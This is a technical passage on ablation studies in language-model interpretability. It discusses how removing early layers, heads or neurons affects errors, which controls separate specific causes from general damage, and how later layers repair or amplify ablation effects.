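Removing the early SSM paths lowered the model's MMLU score from .568 to .255, while removing the late ones lowered it only to .538. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives .25, and on 2,000 questions a score of .255 is indistinguishable from guessing. A model would get this score if it could no longer understand the questions, but also if it understood them and had lost the relevant facts. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the model's knowledge depends on its early blocks.

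The other columns give a little more evidence. Removing the early SSM paths brought every test score close to its floor, as expected if the model could no longer process text properly. Removing early attention had a more selective effect. MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores fell to about chance, but the score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, only fell from .512 to .442, so some ability to follow text must have survived. Removing middle attention had an even more selective effect. The model solved no GSM8K problems but kept most of its score on the other tests.

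GSM8K is also an exception to the rule that late parts matter least, because removing late SSM paths lowered its score more than removing middle ones (to .160 versus .280). However, the comparison used only 50 problems, so the gap is just six problems.

Borobia and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. When they removed all the SSM paths, perplexity rose 53-fold and MMLU fell to .224, but the TruthfulQA score rose from .223 to .263. They suggest that the damaged model may have been less confident in the misleading answers. When a model scores this low on a multiple-choice test, damaging it can turn some wrong answers into right ones, so counting only TruthfulQA errors would make the removal look like an improvement.

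In another experiment, they removed six randomly chosen layers from the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials. Perplexity, normally 7.6, averaged about 350 in the four trials that kept the first layer and rose to 204,370 in the one that removed it. An experiment that removes "the early layers" as a block may therefore mostly be measuring the loss of the first one.

### Causing grammatical errors

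The studies so far ask how much a model gets worse overall. A few look at particular kinds of error. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, caused grammatical errors with a much smaller intervention than removing a layer. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and then passes this through a fixed function. In most recent models that function lets some of a negative value through. Kong and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve, because such neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They then replaced only these neurons' negative pre-activations with zero:

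new pre-activation = max(old pre-activation, 0)

To locate the effect, Kong and colleagues divided the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and intervened on one group at a time. They tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ only slightly. Intervening on the first four layers alone raised errors by 20% on words like "ever" and "any", which usually need a negative context ("nobody has ever", but not "somebody has ever"). Early groups also had the largest effects on subject–verb agreement and on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in. Later groups had much weaker effects. When the researchers added one group after another to the intervention, errors kept accumulating.

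The intervention is narrow enough that a total collapse is unlikely. Disabling the selected neurons in every layer hurt grammar far more than a control that raised perplexity by the same amount. The comparison between layer groups is less reliable, because early interventions tend to do more damage of every kind. The control matched the damage for the whole network, so it does not rule out that disabling neurons in the first four layers reduced general ability more than disabling them in the other groups.

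The experiment shows that a disturbance in the first four layers can cause grammatical errors that the other 28 do not repair. It is much weaker evidence about the errors an intact model makes, because Llama's own mistakes with "ever" might come from the same neurons or from later layers that misuse correct information from them.

### Removing layers to correct errors

An ablation that makes a model better is potentially stronger evidence, because general damage rarely improves performance on a task with many possible answers. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk report such improvements in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026). They tested T5-base, an older model that reads text with one stack of layers and writes its output with a second stack of 12 layers. They removed layers from the second stack while the model summarized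 50 news articles, and scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order. The intact model scored 24.94. Removing layer 11 raised the score by 0.88 points, layer 5 by 0.59 and layer 7 by 0.57. Removing layer 12 lowered it by 0.96.

The gains from removing layers 5, 7 and 11 are weak evidence that those layers were making the summaries worse. The differences are small, they come from 50 summaries with no significance test, and in a search through 12 layers some removals will raise the score by luck. Removing layer 2 lowered the score by 0.64 points, yet removing layers 1 and 2 together lowered it by only 0.07. Either removing layer 1 almost exactly makes up for removing layer 2, or changes of half a point are within the noise. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of error, since a summary can share most of its wording with the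 reference and still get a name wrong.

Removing layers 1 to 3 together lowered the score by 4.47 points, a drop too large to dismiss so easily. Removing them separately lowered it by 0.14, 0.64 and 0.45 points, or 1.23 in total. The three layers seem to compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time understates their importance as a group. The apparent improvements all came from removing layers beyond the first third of the stack, so even if they are real, they are not evidence that errors in these summaries start early.

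*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct attempt to find and remove the source of an error. The researchers trained classifiers to read numbers from the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, while it did arithmetic. The classifiers rely on the fact that language models represent numbers as combinations of waves. If the correct result is readable before a layer but not after it, the layer has "broken" the result. Such a layer comes close to being the origin of the error in the strict sense.

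The model got 90.4% of multiplications right but only 5.9% of divisions. In 94.4% of the failed divisions, the classifiers found the correct result in at least one layer. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because a match at any layer counted. For each operation, Štefánik and colleagues then picked the three layers that most often broke correct results and removed them one at a time.

For multiplication, removing layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, cutting errors by 26%, and neither of the other two removals helped. For division, the suspected layers were 5, 9 and 11, and removing any one of them cut errors by between 27% and 64%. If those reductions are measured from the 94.1% of divisions the model got wrong, accuracy rose from 5.9% to between 31% and 66%. Random damage could hardly produce such an increase when there are hundreds of possible answers. In a 28-layer model,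 layers 4 and 5 are clearly early, layer 9 is on the boundary of the early layers and layer 11 is past it.

Of the three studies, this one makes the best case that some errors depend on an early layer, but it does not show that they originate there. Štefánik and colleagues point out that their classifiers find a negligible number of correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate that layer 5 breaks a correct result in over 10% of divisions. If there were few correct results for layer 5 to break, removing it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing what later layers did. It is also odd that removing any one of three layers helps so much with division. Each layer may damage the result separately, or the intact model may have a problem that many disturbances would fix, such as starting its answer in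 the wrong format. Removing layers that the classifiers had not singled out would help distinguish these explanations.

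## Separating a cause of errors from a part that all output needs

Damage that stops a language model from answering also stops it from making a particular mistake, so the mistake's disappearance alone doesn't show that the damaged part caused it. This problem is worst in the early layers because all later layers build on them.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, caused an extreme collapse of this kind. They identified parameters in Qwen2.5-7B that matter across languages and set the most important 1% of them to zero. Perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state would presumably stop giving both the wrong answer that Sydney is Australia's capital and the right answer that Paris is France's. Zeroing the top 1% of the parameters that matter mainly for one language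 did far less harm, so the number of parameters removed is a poor guide to the damage.

### Two ablations that end the same errors

In this hypothetical example, a 32-layer model names a larger city instead of the capital on 200 questions about capitals, and answers 200 similar questions correctly. A researcher removes the whole first layer in one test and a single attention head in layer 6 in another. The error margin compares the larger city with the capital, and the loss is the average per token on ordinary text.

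| | Intact model | First layer removed | Head in layer 6 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200 failing prompts** | | | |
| Original wrong answer | 200 | 4 | 30 |
| Right answer | 0 | 2 | 164 |
| Anything else | 0 | 194 | 6 |
| Capital's logit above the larger city's | 0 | 92 | 168 |
| Average error margin | +2.0 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| **200 correct prompts** | | | |
| Right answer | 200 | 5 | 194 |
| Average error margin | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.9 |
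| **Ordinary text** | | | |
| Loss | 2.50 | 9.00 | 2.52 |

Removing the first layer ends 98% of the original errors, but it also ends 97.5% of the correct answers. Removing the head ends 85% of the errors and only 3% of the correct answers. A researcher who counts only the original errors would miss this difference and blame the first layer.

The error margin on the failing prompts is misleading too. Removing the first layer eliminates 95% of it, but the margin on the correct prompts also shrinks almost to zero, so the model has stopped distinguishing between the two cities. Removing the head moves the margin past zero on the failing prompts and hardly changes it on the correct ones.

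Scoring only the two candidate cities is even more misleading. Without the first layer, the difference between their logits is mostly noise, so the capital has the higher logit on 92 of the 200 failing prompts. The researcher would report that removing the layer had corrected 46% of the errors, even though the model gives the right answer on only two prompts.

Comparing the sizes of the two changes in margin is safer than subtracting one from the other. Removing the first layer lowers the margin by 1.9 on failing prompts and raises it by 2.9 on correct ones, while removing the head changes it by 3.5 and 0.1. The head therefore affects mostly the failing prompts, and the first layer affects both kinds. Subtracting can make the first layer look more specific, because its difference is 4.8 and the head's is 3.6.

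The number of right answers clearly separates the two ablations, but it needs a baseline. The researcher chose the failing prompts because the model got them wrong, so the score on them can only rise. In some of the 164 corrections, the right and wrong answers may have been so nearly tied that any small disturbance would have flipped the result. Removing other heads from layer 6 would show how many. Even if removing this head corrected far more prompts than removing the others, that would not prove that the error began in this head, since removing a component that works correctly can compensate for a fault elsewhere.

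### A random control does not test specificity

Researchers often compare an ablation with the removal of randomly chosen components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows that components can easily pass this test without being specific to anything. Li and Subramani studied circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a behaviour, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, working out who received something in a sentence with two names, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones.

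For each task, they scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples using EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effect of swapping a component's activations without carrying out every swap. The task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples.

The control for each circuit was a random set of components from outside it, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. On average, zeroing an EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by more than zeroing its control did, and the difference was 56% of the intact model's accuracy. For RelP circuits, the average difference was 11%. By this standard, most of the circuits mattered for their tasks.

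Li and Subramani next asked whether a task depended on its own circuit more than on the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A after removing A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A after removing another task's circuit

Both terms concern the same task, so a task does not look specific merely because it is easy to disrupt. They ran the same procedure on individual MLP neurons, and these models have between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

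| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap of one example's circuit with the task's circuit, heads and MLP blocks (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| The same overlap, neurons (median) | 3.9% | 4.5% |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Using average activations instead of zeros gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so the zeros do not explain the result. The harm is probably similar because the circuits share most of their parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, including one in layer 4 that attends mainly to the first token, an attention sink.

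Components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits were usually no more specific. The exception was addition, where removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

Neurons were much more specific, except those for the two-name task, whose removal left accuracy on that task unchanged. But the neurons that mattered mostly changed from one example to the next, so a researcher who traces an error to particular neurons may find that they play no part in the next instance of the same error.

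Li and Subramani measured abilities rather than errors, and only on tasks with short answers, but the lesson about controls also applies to errors. Beating a random control shows that a component matters more than a typical one, which would be true of the first layer in almost any model. To connect a component to one kind of error, researchers also need to know how removing it affects everything else.

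### What a control has to match

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies models with 28 or 32 layers that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the Countdown task, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 with 6 × (8 − 4). Zeroing the highest-ranked parts of layers 2 to 8 cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. As a control, zeroing the same number of random parts, or of parts in layers 16 to 24, left accuracy at 89.4%. These controls show that the drop depended on which parts were zeroed, but not whether the model needs those parts for all its output.

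These early parts clearly matter far more than most. But the test did not cover ordinary text or a second task, so accuracy might have fallen because the model could no longer write any equation. Kong, Lee and Jo claim only that the parts contribute to Countdown performance, and the evidence supports that claim.

A control needs to match the removed parts in depth as well as number. Borobia and colleagues removed the six ordinary attention layers from the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B, and perplexity rose to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five trials, 66 times as high. But a random draw can include the first layer, whose removal does far more harm than that of most others. One such draw may account for most of the average, which could make the attention layers look less important than they are.

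Choosing the control from the same layers as the target avoids this problem. A stricter control also does the same amount of general damage, as when Kong, Ning and colleagues compared their grammar neurons with a disturbance that raised perplexity by the same amount.

### Misplaced interventions and scores that cannot fall

All these comparisons assume that the code removes the intended component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a program that failed to do this. In GPT-2 Small, each attention block computes the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then mixes them with an output matrix. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

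Huang compared this with the correct procedure on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two procedures' measured effects were almost unrelated across the model's 144 heads (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Each list has a clear ranking, so neither would look suspicious by itself.

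Even correct code can also remove more than the researcher intends. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a genome. Some of their blocks contain a normalization step that passes information along the whole sequence. Removing these blocks from a trained network made them look 8.3 to 16.1 times as important as training a new network without them did. Transformers normalize each token separately, so they avoid this particular problem, but the same kind of mistake is possible whenever a block has two functions.

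The choice of score can also make the damage from a removal look more specific than it is. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right but none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison, so its arithmetic accuracy could not fall any further. Because of this floor effect, any removal that damaged copying would have seemed to leave arithmetic intact when measured by accuracy, however much general harm it did. Accuracy can also hide damage to a task the model performs almost perfectly, because the model can become much less confident without changing its answers.

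Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can still fall when accuracy is zero. On half of the copying prompts, the five heads that mattered most were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 (written as layer.head), four of which are in the first two of 12 layers. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen five.

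The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139, but about 8% of the random draws had at least as large a difference. In a rerun with more prompts, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of the draws had one at least as large. The same test did find evidence of specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers. In GPT-2 Small, the heads have a real and repeatable effect, but many tasks may well need them, which would also fit their position near the start of the network.

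### Checking which abilities survive

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives a good example of an intervention that removes an error and spares other abilities. The researchers studied Laya, a 28-layer model that classifies texts by choosing among options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often chose by name rather than by description. They blocked attention from each option to its own name in layers 14 to 17, and separately removed the heads that seemed to promote the error most. The table shows results for a fine-tuned version of the model. The middle column covers kinds of question that the researchers had not used to choose the layers or heads.

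| Intervention | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with the names in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Block attention to names, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Remove top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Remove top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Remove top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Remove 80 random heads | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Removing the top 80 of the model's 448 heads prevents far more errors than the random control (middle column), but it also destroys more than half of the model's ordinary accuracy. Blocking attention to the names prevents even more errors and barely reduces ordinary accuracy. It also turns errors into right answers, with the model choosing the option with the correct description 77.5% of the time, up from 23.1%. Blocking attention to the question, the text or the other options in the same layers had little effect.

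The accuracy check can reveal general damage, but not whether the model has lost the ability to use names when it should. When the names are in place, name and description agree, so the model can do well after losing either one. Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers, but they found the effect in the middle layers.

Perplexity is a useful check for general damage, but it depends on which outputs the researcher includes. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares several methods for choosing what to ablate to reduce demographic bias. One method left perplexity almost unchanged (−0.4%) and another raised it by 30%, yet about 7.5% of outputs were invalid in both cases. The perplexity figures cover only valid outputs, so a model could produce more invalid ones without raising them. Counting invalid outputs separately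 would reveal such an increase.

### Estimating effects from many random ablations

Removing one component at a time misses those that back each other up. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, address this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a given input, they remove a random 5 to 10% of a model's components and record the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. After repeating this at least 50,000 times with different random selections, they fit a linear regression:

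predicted margin = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ is the component's estimated contribution. The margin is positive when the model is right, so a component with a negative wᵢ pushes the model towards the error.

COAR can detect shared responsibility, but the size of its estimate depends on how much the researcher removes at once. In the toy model with two early parts that both list Sydney as the capital, the error margin is +4 logits unless both parts are missing, when it is 0. Removing one part at a time therefore gives each a score of zero. Suppose instead that each part independently has a 50% chance of being absent in any trial. The average margin is then 4 when the first part is present and 2 when it is absent, so COAR's regression assigns that part 2 logits of the error, and the other part gets the same. If each part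 is absent only 10% of the time, the averages are 4 and 3.6, and each part gets 0.4.

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers, though they also report that COAR predicts the effects of ablations in the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2. In an image model with 22,720 components, COAR's predictions for new random removals had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on single removals.

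Their editing method, COAR-Edit, looks for components that matter for one error and not for other examples. It compares each component's estimated contribution on target examples, which the model gets wrong, with its contribution on a reference set:

score = (average w on target examples − average w on reference examples) / standard error of the difference

To correct the error, the researcher removes the components with the most negative scores. In one case, removing three components changed the model's answer from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues corrected every misclassified image in the validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. This shows that narrow repairs are possible, but a search through 22,720 components may find three that change the answer for one image without having much to do with why the model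 got it wrong.

A test is more convincing when the cause of the errors is known. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which a blue square often marked aeroplanes, so adding the square to other images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then used COAR-Edit to select 25 components by comparing ten pairs of images, with and without the square. Removing those components raised accuracy on new images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by at most one percentage point.

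The score subtracts signed effects, so it does not guarantee specificity on its own. In the constructed example about capitals, the same subtraction favoured the first layer over the head. A component that helps on all the reference examples can get a very negative score even if it has no effect on the error, unless its effects vary enough for the standard error to offset this. In these experiments, the preserved overall accuracy, rather than the score, rules out general damage.

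### Double dissociation

Neurologists have a similar problem, since a patient with severe brain damage may fail almost any test. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare targeted ablation to the study of brain lesions, where researchers use double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines this as a pattern in which damage to one area impairs one function but not another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. In the classic example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

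Either half of this pattern is weak evidence on its own. If an ablation ends a model's errors about capitals but not its arithmetic errors, the errors about capitals may be easier to disrupt. A second ablation that ends only the arithmetic errors rules out this explanation. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose that a single quantity, such as the amount of general damage, determines both error counts, and that more damage never increases either count. If the first ablation leaves fewer errors about capitals than the second, it must have done more damage, so it cannot leave more arithmetic errors. If it does, general damage alone does not explain the results.

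In practice the pattern is rarely this clear. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the same nerve pathway. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% and repeated every word. No single scale of severity can account for both patients. Across the whole group, though, the two scores correlated at 0.73, so most patients who did badly at one task also did badly at the other.

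A double dissociation also doesn't prove that a network has separate modules for the two functions. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice, who produced a double dissociation by damaging a small neural network that had no such modules.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this kind of reasoning on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early games console and removed each of its 3,510 transistors individually, checking whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only some of them.

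The 1,560 transistors that every game needs are like the early components that all text needs, and testing more than one game is enough to identify them. The other 385 are harder to interpret. Disabling some of them stopped only one game, so a researcher could easily find a "Donkey Kong transistor" and a "Space Invaders transistor" that form a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, and one game happens to need an operation that another does not.

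If removing an early component ends only errors about capitals, the component might likewise perform a general operation that those prompts happen to require. Jonas and Kording suggest testing behaviours that isolate a single function. For a language model, this could mean rewording the questions about capitals and adding questions on other subjects in the original wording. If the removal affects questions in the original wording, whatever their subject, but not the reworded questions about capitals, the component is not specific to capitals.

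### A minimum set of controls

Before claiming that an error specifically depends on an early component, a researcher should at least:

- check that the code changes only the intended component, and that undoing the change restores the original output;
- record whether each error becomes the right answer, a different wrong answer or gibberish;
- run the same ablation on matched prompts that the model gets right, and on an unrelated task where its score has room to fall;
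- measure the loss on ordinary text, and count invalid outputs separately;
- compare the result with many random removals of the same number and type of components from the same layers, and preferably with one that does as much general damage;
- select the component on one set of prompts and test it on another;
- repeat the test with a different replacement value, such as an average instead of zero.

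## How later layers cancel, pass on or amplify an early change

Later layers can respond to an ablation in a way that hides most of its effect, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one head adds 2 logits to Sydney's lead over Canberra, and removing it causes a later head to add 1.6 logits more than usual. Sydney's lead then falls by only 0.4 logits. So a small effect at the output doesn't mean that the original change was small, or that the ablated component didn't contribute to the error. Other changes pass through the later layers unaltered or grow on the way.

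### How much of the loss later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair one layer at a time in their 32-layer model and called it the Hydra effect. They replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then recalculated how much each later layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP blocks often lower that answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

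When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response, the closest match of any layer. The model repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore cannot be the whole explanation for self-repair, although an earlier theory held that models learn it that way.

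Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect also occurs on ordinary text and with smaller ablations. They replaced the output of single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of training text, and calculated:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Self-repair is the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect. If a head normally contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

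Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of every model they tested, but it was rarely complete and varied widely. After they removed a given head, later components restored almost none of its contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, in which case removing the head made the correct token more likely. So a researcher studying one wrong answer can't correct an ablation result by assuming that 70% of the effect is missing.

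Much of the repair came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of what a head in layer 30 had contributed. Many of the strongest repairing neurons normally cancel part of the head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed. Janiak and colleagues found the same pattern in heads that erase an early head's output, which led attribution to overstate the early head's importance. The repairing neurons also changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

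### Why early ablations look different

The formula can also give a negative result. If a component writes nothing towards the answer, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by 3, self-repair is −3 − 0 = −3. The later layers added to the loss instead of making up for it, because they depended on the component's output. Rushing and Nanda call such cases downstream breakage and leave them for future work.

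The early layers in the Hydra experiments fit this description because their total effects are large and their direct effects negligible. At least by this measure, then, ablating a later layer typically leads to repair, while ablating an early one typically leads to breakage. Rushing and Nanda also noticed informally that two kinds of head don't seem to be repaired: heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They suggest that these steps may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them.

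However, the measure can only detect the repair of a direct push towards a word. If a second early head took over joining the pieces of a surname, the only sign would be less damage than expected. This kind of repair may well happen, since Belrose and colleagues could skip any layer of Pythia-6.9B except the first without much loss. But that result could also mean that most of these layers' output matters little for the average token. McGrath and colleagues list a Hydra effect for such intermediate features as an open question.

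### A response that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that respond to an ablation were already at work in the intact model, although the word "repair" suggests that they switch on only after the damage. A single ablation cannot settle the question because it compares only two states, with the component and without it, so they varied the strength of a component's signal in steps.

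The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

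Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to some value v then amounts to a dose λ:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the partner statement's value.

Standard ablations control the dose poorly. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as far as a swap would. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the correct signal. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives doses near zero overall, but the dose can be large for a pair whose activations are close together.

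Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict at each dose. (A direction here is a neuron or one of the fixed patterns that a head or MLP block can write.) To do so, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead over the wrong one fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, this contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

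E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. The authors call a direction with a positive γ, which passes the core's signal on, a relay, and one with a negative γ, which works against the core, a counterweight.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. Its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, was −2.1 in the intact model (λ = 1) and +1.1 when the core had its partner's value (λ = −1). The line through these points is approximately E = −0.5 − 1.6λ. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) would therefore change the neuron's contribution from −2.1 to −0.5. This looks like 1.6 logits of repair, but the neuron's response to the core follows the same line throughout. The neuron supports the right verdict at λ = −1 because it counteracts the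 core's signal, which then supports the wrong verdict.

Of the 81 directions, 68 responded to the core with a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Separate evidence that the responses are linear comes from doses of ½ and −½, which the researchers left out when fitting the lines. The lines predicted the contributions at these doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would have produced a bend instead.

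The model's weights provide separate evidence that the response exists before any ablation. Components that read directions closer to what the core writes tended to have a larger γ (rank correlation 0.73). But this match predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so the correlation is not specific to γ.

The argument is convincing for this task. It also accounts for some older findings, since seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit were counterweights. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere. The earliest core was in layer 18 of 32, well past the first third. An early component's output passes through many more nonlinear steps, and nobody has shown that the responses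 to it are also linear.

### Two estimates of the effect of rescaling

Some repair requires no component to respond at all. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, so the model's last rescaling step divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

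Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the vector so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The two figures measure different things, so they hardly conflict.

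| | About 30% | At most 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Moving the core's activation towards, and beyond, its value on a matched statement |
| Rescaling as a share of | The removed head's direct effect | The change in one later neuron's contribution |
| Cases | The 2% of tokens where each head contributes most, in several models | One neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements each |

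Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, because the head's output usually points the same way as the rest of that vector. Moving the core to its partner's value replaces one normal activation with another, so the vector's size stays almost the same. Within the normal range of doses, rescaling explained at most 0.6% of a neuron's response, and the 4.5% figure comes from an extreme dose. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletions. The 4.5% figure also covers only a single neuron's contribution, so it excludes the main route in the formula above, where rescaling amplifies everything else in the final vector.

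The 30% figure is rough. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the original ratios were too extreme to average. They advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the direct effect.

Rescaling matters less in a study of errors than you would expect from either figure. It multiplies the error margin by the same factor as the logits, so a 2% change in scale shifts a margin of +2 by only 0.04.

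### Two causes of one error

Mueller describes the general problem with an example from philosophy. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so testing the throws one at a time suggests that neither broke it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed.

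In the toy model, two early parts, A and B, both list Sydney as Australia's capital. This is overdetermination, because removing either part alone changes nothing. It would be preemption if B wrote nothing while A was active and made up for 70% of the loss when A was removed.

| | Error margin with overdetermination | Error margin with preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +4 | +4 |
| A removed | +4 | +2.8 |
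| B removed | +4 | +4 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's output inserted into a neutral run | +4 | +4 |
| Only B's output inserted into a neutral run | +4 | +2.8 |

When A preempts B, removing one part at a time detects A but shows less than a third of its importance, and it misses B completely. If a researcher then repaired only A, the model would still answer Sydney.

Removing the parts together exposes both arrangements, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Mueller therefore recommends inserting a component's output where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present. In the table, insertion finds both causes in both cases. He also suggests testing on varied prompts, because two components that do the same thing on one narrow set of prompts may behave differently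 on another.

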